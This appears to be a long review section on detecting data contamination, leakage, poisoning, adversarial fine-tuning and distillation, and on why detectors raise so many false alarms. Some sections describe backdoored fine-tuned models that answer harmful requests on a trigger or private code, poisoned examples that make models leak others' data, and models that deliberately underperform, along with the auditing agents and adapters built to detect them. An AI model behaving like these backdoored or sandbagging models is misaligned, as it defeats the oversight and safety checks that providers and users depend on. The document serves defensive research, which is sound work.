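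Most outsiders can't search a developer's training data, so they have to look for signs of contamination in the model. A model tends to assign unusually high probability to text it has trained on. Perplexity can measure this, as can Min-k%, which looks only at the least probable tokens in a text. Another method, CDD, samples many answers to the same question and checks whether they are suspiciously alike.

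Sela (2026) fine-tuned small models (70 to 410 million parameters) on known test questions and then tried to detect the leakage, as reported in *No Memorization, No Detection*. CDD did no better than chance in most conditions. It worked only when the model had memorised the questions word for word, and a model can benefit from seeing a question without memorising it. Perplexity and Min-k% did better than CDD in every condition where any method beat chance.

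Those two methods have trouble with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of training it to predict a given text. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they often came close to random guessing on questions used in that stage. The paper's own method did best, with an average AUROC of 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on another. Reworded questions also cause problems. *DVD* (2026) reports that widely used detectors failed on models trained only on variants of the test.

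It is apparently much easier to tell whether a model has trained on a dataset than whether it has trained on a particular question. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a method that puts examples from a dataset into the prompt and measures how they affect the model's predictions. It separated datasets that the models had trained on from unseen ones with an AUROC of 99.9%. The method also responds to related material, such as synthetic data modelled on a benchmark, which makes it harder to evade by rewording. But a positive result could mean only that the developer used the benchmark's official training questions, which is usually allowed.

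### Fitting a scaler too early

Leakage can also occur when every record is in the right file. Many machine-learning programs rescale their data before training, so that a column of ages and a column of salaries have comparable sizes. A common type of scaler finds the smallest and largest values in a column and replaces each value *x* with

(*x* − min) / (max − min).

Suppose four training records have the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the only test record has the value 20. The scaled values depend on whether the programmer fits the scaler (finds the minimum and maximum) before or after separating out the test record.

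| When the programmer fits the scaler | Training records | Test record |
|---|---|---|
| Before the split, on all five records | 0, 0.11, 0.22, 0.33 | 1 |
| After the split, on the training records | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 3 |

In the first row, the test record has compressed the training values into the bottom third of the scale, so the training data contains information about the test. The test value also falls inside the expected range. In the second row, the test value falls far outside the range of the training values, as an unexpected new value might in real use, and the score will reflect how well the model handles it.

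When the training and test data are similar, a mistake like this often changes the score very little. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a much larger effect. The researchers generated 200 records with 10,000 random features and random yes-or-no labels, so no model should be right more than about half the time. Their program chose the 25 features that best matched the labels before it split the data. With so many features, some matched the labels by luck, including the labels of the test records, and the model scored 76%.

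Their detector finds these mistakes with static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. The researchers labelled each relevant function in several popular libraries. Some functions, such as one that fills a blank cell with a fixed value, treat every row separately. Others, such as one that fits a scaler, combine information from many rows, and only these can carry information from a test record to a training record.

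To check the scaler example, the tool starts at the line that trains the model and traces the training data back through the program. It finds that the data came from a scaler fitted on the full table. It then traces the test data back to the same table, so it reports a leak. If the programmer moves the split above the scaler, the training data no longer depends on any test record and the warning disappears. This is a fixed rule, but it applies to the code instead of the data, so it would give the same answer whatever numbers the table contained.

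Yang and colleagues checked 100 public notebooks (documents that mix code with notes and results) by hand. The tool could analyse 94 of them. It reported 41 leaks, of which 40 were real, and missed another 19, giving a precision of 97.6% and a detection rate of 67.8%. The most common reason for a miss was an unsupported library. Manual checking was also difficult, and the researchers had to correct their own labels for seven notebooks.

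They then ran the tool on more than 100,000 notebooks from GitHub, and it reported at least one leak in 29.6% of them. It reported preprocessing leaks in 32.9% of the notebooks that rescaled their data. It also checked for overlap between training and test sets, and for repeated use of the same test data to choose between models.

*LeakageDetector* (AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues, 2025) turned this analysis into a plugin for the code editor PyCharm. The plugin highlights the offending line and offers a quick fix. For the scaler, the fix would move the split or insert a placeholder for one. A later version, *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), works in notebooks and can pass the problem to an AI coding assistant. Neither team measured the detection accuracy again, and both relied on the 2022 results. Some of the fixes also need a careful user. When a program uses its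 test data repeatedly, the PyCharm plugin gives each use a new name and adds a note that fresh data is needed. If the programmer loads the same data under the new names, the leak remains.

Static analysis can't detect leaks that depend on what the data means. AlOmar and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts yearly salaries from a table that includes monthly salaries. The code may be correct, but the model only has to multiply the monthly salary by 12. Similarly, a random split is fine for unrelated records but wrong for daily share prices, because the model could train on Tuesday's and Thursday's prices and be tested on Wednesday's. Static analysis of the current notebook also can't show whether a programmer used the same test set in last week's version.

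These notebooks mostly train small models on tables, so the percentages don't directly apply to large language models. But developers of large language models can also use test data repeatedly. If a developer tries twenty mixtures of web text and keeps the one with the best benchmark score, the benchmark has influenced the training even if none of its questions are in the data, so a search of the training data would not find the leakage.

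### Confidential records that a model can repeat

Pattern matching can catch some confidential data, such as passwords with a distinctive form. But a company may also want to protect an ordinary-looking question that an expert wrote for its fine-tuning set, and no pattern will distinguish that from a question anyone could have written. In a September 2026 paper, Furukawa and Oprea studied how such questions could leak when a company collects fine-tuning examples from many contributors. One contributor submits poisoned examples that make the finished model more likely to reproduce other people's questions.

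The model leaked some questions even without the poison. Before fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, could produce 0.04% of the mathematics questions almost word for word. After ordinary fine-tuning it produced 2.38%, and when the researchers added 100 poisoned examples to the 5,040 clean ones it produced 8.44%. The poison had little effect on the models' measured performance, so a benchmark would not have exposed the problem.

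The researchers then tried to filter out the poison before training. They applied three text anomaly detectors, CVDD, DATE and SIK, to the questions alone, the answers alone, and the two together. They set the cut-off to flag the most unusual 2% of examples, roughly the true share of poison. This gave the detectors an advantage, since a real company wouldn't know that share. They also asked an LLM judge to assess each complete example for relevance, safety, privacy and other qualities.

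According to the paper's text, most of these ten configurations found no poison, but its table shows a score of zero for only five. The best, CVDD on the answers alone, found 38.8% of the poison with a precision of 36.9%. The judge found 4.1% with a precision of 1.7%, slightly worse than picking examples at random. Its instructions mentioned confidentiality, but each poisoned example was a harmless piece of mathematics with nothing confidential in it, and was dangerous only because of what it would teach the model to do with other people's examples.

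A simple count of repeated questions might have found the poisoned examples better than DATE did, at least as long as the wording stayed the same. Applied to the questions alone, DATE had a detection rate of 40% but a precision of only 2%. It flagged about 100 examples, which means it caught two of just five poisoned questions. The researchers had removed duplicates before scoring, so the 100 poisoned examples must have used only a handful of distinct questions, each repeated many times.

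The company can also test the finished model for leaks, and it has an advantage over outsiders because it knows the training data. Furukawa and Oprea drew roughly 40,000 samples from each model and counted the training questions that at least one sample nearly reproduced. This count depends on the number of samples. With more samples, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 nearly reproduced 19.3% of the questions, so a low count from a short test is only weak evidence that a model doesn't leak. Training the model to predict only the answers, not the questions, reduced the leakage, but in most configurations the poison still increased it.

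## Can detectors tell when someone is getting round the rules on training?

Whether a record or a training job breaks a rule depends on facts about consent and purpose. When nobody has documented those facts, a detector has to find signs of a violation in the text or in the trained model's behaviour.

### Where the rules come from

Companies that let customers fine-tune a hosted model have usage policies that forbid, for example, training it to help with crimes. Developers also set rules for their own training, and some exclude topics such as dangerous biology from the data. Dataset publishers attach licences, and website owners post notices refusing to let their content be used for AI training. Many model companies' terms of service forbid customers to train a competing model on their models' outputs.

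The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs declared by copyright holders. They must also publish a summary of the content they trained on. These duties began to apply in August 2025. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its signatories promise, among other things, that their crawlers will follow robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers should not visit.

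Most of these rules have a part that a program can test exactly and a part that needs judgement.

| Source of the rule | What an exact test can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy for fine-tuning | Whether the customer's account has been banned | Whether the data would make the model harmful |
| Developer's ban on a topic | Whether a page comes from an excluded site or contains a listed term | Whether an article on viruses is ordinary medicine |
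| Licence | Whether the licence field names a permitted licence | Whether the field is right, and whether the planned use counts as commercial |
| Website's opt-out | Whether robots.txt excludes the crawler | Whether a page elsewhere is a copy of excluded text |
| Copyright duties in the AI Act | Whether the developer has published a summary | Whether the summary is detailed enough |
| Ban on training rival models | Whether an account is in a permitted country | Whether a customer is collecting answers to train a rival |

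A licence check is easy to program, but the licence field is often empty or wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023, found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. A developer who kept only datasets with a permissive licence in that field would discard many that were safe to use and could still train on some whose authors had forbidden it.

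### Screening the records one at a time

Providers of fine-tuning services usually can't check a customer's purpose, so they check the customer's data. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training, and the job fails if anything exceeds a set severity, according to *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. After training, Azure simulates conversations with the new model and blocks its release if too many answers are harmful. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a similar test of the finished model, with 13 categories and a pass threshold for each. OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning platform to new users and is winding it down, but anyone who trains models on customers' data will face the same problem.

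Record-level moderation checks what a text contains, which may have little to do with why the customer wants it. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, complained that Azure had rejected a job because of 70 violent examples, which her organisation needed to train a classifier. The organisation already had permission to change the content filters on finished models, but the check on training data was separate.

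Moderation tools also disagree with one another. In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, a user removed every conversation that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, but Azure still rejected the file without identifying the offending rows. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected a file even though its own public moderation model had flagged nothing in it, even at a very low cut-off. OpenAI told the customer that either too many examples broke its policies or the file was an attempt to make the model produce outputs that did. The second reason looks like a judgement about the dataset as a whole, and the customer had no way to reproduce that judgement.

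The same data can also get a different verdict on a later run. Another customer, in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, repeated an old job with the same data and settings, and the new model failed a safety test that the earlier one had passed. Someone replied to the post that OpenAI had rolled out a fix. These customers didn't publish their data, so it is hard to know which rejections were mistakes, and individual complaints don't show how common such mistakes are.

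Missed violations are probably the more serious problem. A dataset can break policy even if each record passes inspection on its own. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, describes early experiments in which researchers weakened the safeguards of two models. The training data included openly harmful records and others that moderation tools did not flag.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, ran OpenAI's moderation model on the data from eight published attacks. It flagged nothing in most of the datasets. The two with the most flagged records both drew on HelpSteer, an ordinary public dataset. The model flags 10.75% of HelpSteer, including a passage about why people are afraid of death. In one of those two attack datasets, 1% of the records were adversarial, but the model flagged only benign ones.

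### An agent that audits the whole job

A company that fine-tunes a model for a customer can inspect the dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model. Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent, a language model that uses software tools over many steps, to examine all three. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, with written instructions but no special training.

The agent could read individual records or have another model summarise the whole dataset. It could put the same question to both models and compare the answers. It could also run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either as written or adapted to something suspicious in the data. It could write and run short programs too. When it had enough evidence, it gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

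The adapted benchmark matters because an ordinary safety test can miss a backdoor, while the training data may contain clues to what triggers it. In one audit, the agent worked out from a few records that the customer was teaching the model a private code. It then used that code to ask the original and fine-tuned models a harmful question. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned one answered the question.

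The researchers tested the agent on eight adversarial fine-tuned models and five benign ones. Some of the adversarial models obeyed harmful requests only when given a particular instruction or trigger, and others had been trained to write insecure code. The training data for the benign models included general instructions, questions about proteins and disease, and text in Kashmiri, a language with little training data available. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of adversarial models and 100 of benign ones per set.

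The table gives the detection rate at three false-positive rates.

| What the agent could use | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Dataset and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Dataset, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| The same, plus summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
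| The same, plus summaries and programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

With every tool available, the agent detected 56.2% of the adversarial jobs at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 23.1% when it had only the dataset. That 1% is a single false alarm in 100 benign audits. Raising the cut-off enough to avoid it would reduce detections from 90 of 160 audits to 10. If the benign audits had been independent, one false alarm would be consistent with a true rate between about 0.03% and 5.4%. But they were 20 repeats on each of five models, so the rate for other harmless jobs is even more uncertain.

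More tools did not always help. An agent that could read the dataset did slightly worse when it could also question the models. Adding summaries to the adapted benchmark cut detection at 1% false positives from 47.7% to 4.2%, and adding the ability to run programs raised it to 56.2%. These swings were probably due less to the tools than to one or two harmless audits that happened to get very high scores and moved the cut-off. At 5% false positives, the detection rates for those three sets of tools were within three percentage points. On AUROC, the full set did worse than access to the dataset alone.

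Some of the false alarms had a reasonable basis. The Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very coherent or useful. Other harmless training can weaken a model's safeguards slightly, and an agent with better tools is more likely to notice this. In other cases the agent seems to have misread the data. It gave the protein job high scores because it mistook the records for false medical information.

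The policy determines whether a weakened but well-meant model counts as a false alarm. Flagging the Kashmiri job is a mistake if the rule is against malicious customers, but it may be right if the rule is against releasing unsafe models. Egler and colleagues counted all five of these jobs as benign, and they acknowledge that a strong enough auditor can get a benign model to misbehave. A provider using such an agent would have to decide which rule it was enforcing before choosing a cut-off.

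With all tools available, the agent detected each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. The hardest to detect was a dataset of number sequences that contained nothing a reader would recognise as harmful. The summaries were useful for the dataset with 1% adversarial records, since an agent that reads only a few records will probably miss the adversarial ones.

Repeating the audit improved detection in another experiment, where a second-level agent read the reports of ten auditors, investigated further, and gave a final score. Using only the dataset and questions to the models, this agent detected 49.4% of adversarial jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. A single audit with those tools cost about $1 and the average fine-tuning job cost $120, so ten audits would add less than 10% to the cost of a job.

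These results may understate what an agent could do today, because current models are far more capable than Claude Sonnet 4. A more capable agent should be better at working out what a dataset would teach a model, though it may also find more faults in harmless models. Egler and colleagues did not consider their version ready for production, because it would miss nearly half of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

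### Getting the model to describe what it learned

The auditing agent has to guess what to ask. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried training models to report their own behaviour. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer adds to a model without changing its original weights.

They started with one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and made nearly 600 fine-tuned versions of it, each with a known habit. One version introduced errors when a user asked it to fix spelling, for example, and another played down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter to work with all of them. If *M* is the original model, Δᵢ is the change that gave version *i* its habit, and *A* is the adapter, the combined model is *M* + Δᵢ + *A*. Its training minimises the average of

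−ln *p*(*y* | *x*),

where *x* is a question such as "Are there unique behaviors you display only on specific prompts?" and *y* is a correct description of the habit. Only *A* changes during this training. Because the same adapter has to work for hundreds of different habits, it can't simply memorise one answer. A second round of training teaches the combined model to prefer accurate descriptions to wrong ones.

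A provider could then attach the adapter to a customer's fine-tuned model and prompt the model to describe what it had learned. The researchers tried this on nine models that behaved normally in plain text but complied with harmful requests in code. The adapter's training had included nothing of this kind. A separate language model condensed the answers into five guesses about each model's hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

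They repeated the last step five times for each model. The guesses included the right behaviour in 26 of the 45 runs (57.8%), and in at least one run for seven of the nine models. Only 7% to 28% of the individual answers were correct, depending on the model. The answers indicated that the models would comply with harmful requests, but did not mention the code. That would be enough for a provider to block the release, though an investigator would still have to find out how the customer planned to use the model.

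The 57.8% isn't comparable with the auditing agent's 56.2%, because Shenoy and colleagues allowed five guesses per model and gave no false-positive rate for this test. They report that the adapter has a high false-positive rate in general, because answers from models without any of the trained habits tend to report them anyway. In a different test, they looked for models that were deliberately underperforming. Answers from two models that did this reported something like it 33.0% of the time, compared with 15.8% for similar models without the habit.

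An adapter is therefore probably more useful for deciding what to investigate than for rejecting customers automatically. An auditing agent could test each of the five guesses against the model's actual behavior. Building the adapter is expensive because it requires hundreds of specially trained models, but a provider that fine-tunes the same base model for many customers would need to build it only once.

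### Training on another company's model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It is a normal technique, and OpenAI recommends using answers from its larger models to fine-tune its smaller ones. It breaks the rules when the owner of the first model has not allowed it. The training records may look the same in both cases, and the owner rarely sees the rival's dataset. But the owner can see the requests that produced the data, so companies look for distillation in their customer traffic.

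Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. That averages about 700 exchanges per account, which would be unremarkable for a busy customer. One prompt, typical of many that Anthropic saw, only asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning.

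Anthropic used classifiers and behavioural fingerprints to find the campaigns from patterns across many requests. This is dataset-level detection applied to requests instead of training records. Variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, and they concentrated on skills valuable for training, such as coding and tool use. Accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised bursts. Anthropic then identified the companies from internet addresses and other metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

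In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations in a joint advisory and added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. They recommend watching for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and volumes typical of a large enterprise. A company could write each of these as a fixed threshold. But a start-up whose product has just become popular might cross all three, and an operator with thousands of accounts can keep each account below any limit. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

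The agencies also advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, to make the data less useful. This makes false positives harder to correct, because a customer who gets slightly worse answers may never find out, whereas one whose job is rejected can complain.

Neither Anthropic nor the agencies published a detection rate or a false-positive rate. Both would be difficult to calculate, because nobody outside the accused companies has a full list of campaigns to compare with the ones detected. Anthropic's best corroboration comes from the MiniMax campaign, which Anthropic detected before MiniMax released the model it was training. The campaign's timing fitted MiniMax's public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

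Detecting a campaign can be easier than proving who is behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in July 2026, to extract its models' normally hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked part of it to Moonshot, but Johnson's (2026) *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

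Calling distillation an "attack" also makes it sound more clearly illegal than it is. LawAI argues in a commentary that, under current US law, distillation as the AI companies describe it is very unlikely to count as theft of trade secrets, even though it often breaks their terms of service. LawAI considers false identities and other ways of getting round access limits a more serious legal question. If so, evidence of fraudulent accounts may be more useful in court than evidence that somebody trained a model on the answers.

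Some defences don't require a company to recognise distillers. Anthropic explains in its help pages that, on several recent Claude models, only the account that created a block of hidden reasoning, or a linked account, can have the model read that block again. If an unlinked account submits the block, the system drops it and continues with the request. This exact rule about ownership applies whatever the customer's purpose. It makes it harder for a distiller to carry on with saved transcripts after a ban. An honest customer who moves a conversation to an unlinked account may get a slower response that uses more tokens, but this is a minor problem compared with losing the account.

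Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new measures have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, gives the same result as a 10- to 100-fold fall in the number of reasoning tokens extracted. Presumably Anthropic can count only the tokens taken by accounts it has identified as distillers. If some have moved to accounts it hasn't recognised, the real reduction is smaller.

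## Why do detectors raise so many false alarms?

Nearly all training records are innocent, so a detector that is seldom wrong about them can still raise far more false alarms than it catches violations. Three numbers determine what share of its flags are correct: the base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* and the false-positive rate *f*. In a dataset of *N* records, the detector flags *Nbd* real violations and *N*(1 − *b*)*f* innocent records. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives

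precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

In the earlier example of 10 million records with 250 poisoned ones, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate raised 225 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones, a precision of 0.22%. A reviewer who spent a minute on each flag would need about 42 forty-hour weeks to check them all and would find a poisoned record roughly once per working day.

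Raising the detection rate hardly improves precision. A detector that caught all 250 poisoned records would still have a precision of only 0.25%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would double the precision. For half the flags to be correct, a detector that catches 225 poisoned records can flag only 225 of the 9,999,750 clean ones, which is a false-positive rate *f* of about one in 44,000.

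| False-positive rate | Innocent records flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 18% |
| 0.00225% | 225 | 50% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 69% |

Axelsson made this argument about computer break-ins. He described the base-rate fallacy, in which people who hear that a test is 99% accurate tend to assume that a positive result is probably right, however rare the condition is. He imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log entries a day, with two intrusions that each leave traces in ten entries. That base rate of 1 in 50,000 is close to the poisoned corpus's 1 in 40,000. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that flagged every intrusion entry would have a precision of 66%, and one that flagged a more realistic 70% of them would have a precision of 58%. He concluded that detectors needed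 a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 or lower. The anomaly detectors he reviewed had rates at least ten times higher. The best signature detector came close, but US export restrictions prevented him from examining the data from that test.

Even a precision of 50% may be too low if a person has to act on the alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on the people who monitor intrusion detectors, but studies of power stations, steel mills and ships suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time.

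The fallacy is still common in security research. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) surveyed authors, and 77% of those who responded agreed that the fallacy occurs frequently in the field's papers.

### A list of forbidden words

A rule raises a false alarm whenever something innocent fits its pattern. Exact hashes, for example, reject every re-encoded picture. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran a published list of hateful terms over samples of Common Crawl, and the five most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white". "Married to" could appear in almost any biography. Such mistakes are easy to find and correct, because deleting an entry stops all the false alarms it caused. Words like "sex" or "nude" are harder to handle, because they appear in both pornography and medical advice.

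The best-known case is C4, a corpus that Google researchers built from an April 2019 web crawl. Its filters discarded any document that contained a single word from a list originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus without that rule. They found that the rule had removed about 8% of the documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion). The discarded documents were on average more than three times as long as the ones that remained, presumably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word.

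The researchers sorted 100,000 of the discarded documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. They also estimated each document's dialect with a model trained on tweets. The rule removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Among identity terms, the rule was most likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation.

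These removal rates are not false-positive rates, because nobody checked how many of the documents deserved removal. In a small hand-checked sample of discarded documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual, so most of them probably contained the kind of text the rule was meant to remove. Still, a filter that removes two-fifths of the text in a dialect leaves a model with less of that dialect to learn from. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using word blocklists on web data.

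Some later corpora filter pages by their web address rather than by the words on the page. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes filtering adult content with a list of about 3.7 million entries, from a collection that schools use to control internet access. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) combines a blocklist of 4.6 million domains with a score for suspicious words in the address, weighted by severity. Filtering by address keeps an article on sexual health if it is on an ordinary site, but it also removes harmless pages on listed sites. Dolma, another open corpus, used a learned toxicity classifier. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones tend not to release their filters or describe them in detail, so it is hard to say what most developers do now.

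Stranisci and Hardmeier also measured what several of these filters would remove from an August 2024 crawl. They grouped mentions of named people by the person's gender and origin. "Post-colonial" here covers people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
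|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |

The word list and the toxicity classifier removed women's pages more often than men's. The quality classifier removed men's pages more often, and it removed far more text overall. Part of the difference reflects what the pages were about. Among Western women, the occupation whose pages the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor.

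In a more recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) collected sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. Taken at face value, that is a precision of 11.5%, but the sample deliberately overrepresented sentences on which the filters disagreed, so it may be a poor guide to their precision on ordinary text.

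### Rare languages and unusual pages

One of the 500 sentences described how to examine a wart by scraping off a little skin. Neither word list flagged it, but Dolma's classifier did. No single entry in a learned classifier causes such a mistake, so the developer can't fix it by deleting one.

An anomaly detector raises false alarms mostly on whatever is rare in the data it learned from. The overall false-positive rate can hide this. Suppose that 1% of a corpus is in a minority dialect, and the detector flags half of that text but only 0.5% of everything else. Its overall false-positive rate is 0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 0.5%, or just under 1%. A developer who checked only that figure would not discover that filtering out the flagged text had removed half of the text in that dialect.

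*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes two ways this happens. Programs that identify a page's language are unreliable for minority dialects and for languages with little text online, and a perplexity model for such a language may have been trained on too little text to recognise ordinary writing. *BhashaKritika* (2025) reports that its perplexity filter flagged more than 10% of the machine-written text in Tamil and Bengali, an unusually high rate among the Indian languages it covers. The text may have been worse in those languages, but the filter's score alone can't rule out that the scoring model simply models those languages poorly.

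New subjects also cause false alarms. A model trained last year assigns low probability to the name of a drug approved last month or the vocabulary of a new programming tool. A filter can even score common kinds of page too low if it was trained on other kinds as examples of quality. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) examines a widely used quality classifier that appears to favour prose over code. Models trained on the web pages the classifier selected were worse at predicting code than models trained on a more varied selection, and the best results came from adding code back to the filtered pages.

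### Choosing a cut-off, and keeping it

A developer can set the cut-off at a percentile of the scores for trusted records. This works well enough if she can accept a false-positive rate of 5%, but the far lower rates needed to find rare poison are much harder to verify. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* randomly chosen innocent records, she can be 95% confident only that its false-positive rate is below about 3/*n*. To establish a rate of 1 in 44,000, she would need more than 130,000 innocent records with no false alarms, and those records would have to resemble the full corpus.

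Many thresholds are chosen less carefully. Stranisci and Hardmeier used a threshold of 0.8 for two toxicity classifiers because earlier research had used it. Arp and colleagues warn that some researchers choose the threshold that gives the best results on their test data. This inflates the reported performance, and the same balance of detections and false alarms may be impossible to achieve on real data. They recommend choosing the threshold on separate validation data.

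A cut-off that works well at first can also produce more false alarms as the data changes. Suppose innocent records' scores follow a bell curve and the developer sets the cut-off to flag the top 1%. If the next crawl contains more slang or unfamiliar subjects, and the average score rises by half a standard deviation, the same cut-off will flag 3.4% of innocent records. In a corpus of 10 million, that is an extra 240,000 false alarms. *IDSForge* (2026) describes the same problem in network security, where a detector's boundary around normal traffic becomes outdated as the traffic changes.

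The developer could recalculate the cut-off for each crawl so that it always flags the top 1%. This keeps the number of flags steady, but if the new crawl contains more poison, the poison will push the cut-off up and some of it will go unflagged. Setting the cut-off from fresh innocent records would avoid that problem, but somebody has to check that they are innocent.

### What a false alarm costs

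For ordinary web pages, 100,000 false alarms may not matter much. They are 1% of a corpus of 10 million documents, and developers already discard far more. RefinedWeb's pipeline drops about half of all documents for not being in English and 24% of the remainder for poor quality.

If missing a violation costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, acting on a flag is worthwhile when

precision × *M* > (1 − precision) × *F*.

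At a precision of 0.22%, dropping every flagged page is worthwhile if letting in a poisoned page is more than about 444 times as bad as losing an innocent one. That seems plausible for a single page, since one ordinary page in 10 million matters very little. It is harder to justify when the false alarms are concentrated, because losing most of the pages in a dialect does much more damage than losing the same number at random. The decision also depends on what the detector is meant to catch. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes pretraining as "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text, so missing a merely bad page does little harm, but that finding doesn't extend to deliberate poison.

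A false alarm does much more harm if the provider responds by rejecting a customer's fine-tuning job. Suppose the provider rejects any file with a flagged record, and the detector has a 1% false-positive rate. If false alarms are independent, an honest customer who submits 1,000 innocent records has a 99.996% chance of rejection. Auditing each job as a whole avoids this accumulation, but false alarms can still outnumber real detections if few jobs are malicious. The auditing agent that Egler and colleagues tested had a 56% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. If one job in a thousand were malicious, about 18 of every 19 customers rejected at those rates would be innocent.

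Accusing a contributor of poisoning is worse still, because an innocent person could lose her work and reputation. A flag can be a good reason to read someone's other submissions, but at these precisions it is very weak evidence of guilt.

Car makers have also had to choose between reducing false alarms and reducing misses. *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023) reports a test in which a network detector raised false alarms in 0.02% of its checks on control traffic, or six in eight hours. The paper considers even one warning a month to the driver unacceptable, and concludes that avoiding false alarms matters more in a car than avoiding misses. Many security researchers would say the opposite about a company network, where trained staff receive the alarms and a missed break-in can do serious damage.

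A response to an alarm can be delayed or provisional. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alarm is too expensive when intruders are rare, but that ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for deciding when to respond. A fine-tuning provider could similarly hold a flagged job and ask the customer about it before rejecting it.

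### Why good laboratory results did not carry over

By 2010, researchers had published a great deal on anomaly detection for computer networks, but few organisations relied on it. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in a paper that year. *Mind the Gap* (2020) summarises the six difficulties they identified: machine learning is better at finding similarities than differences, errors have serious consequences, the people who run the network can't tell from an alarm what it means for them, normal traffic varies enormously, sound evaluation is hard, and attackers adapt.

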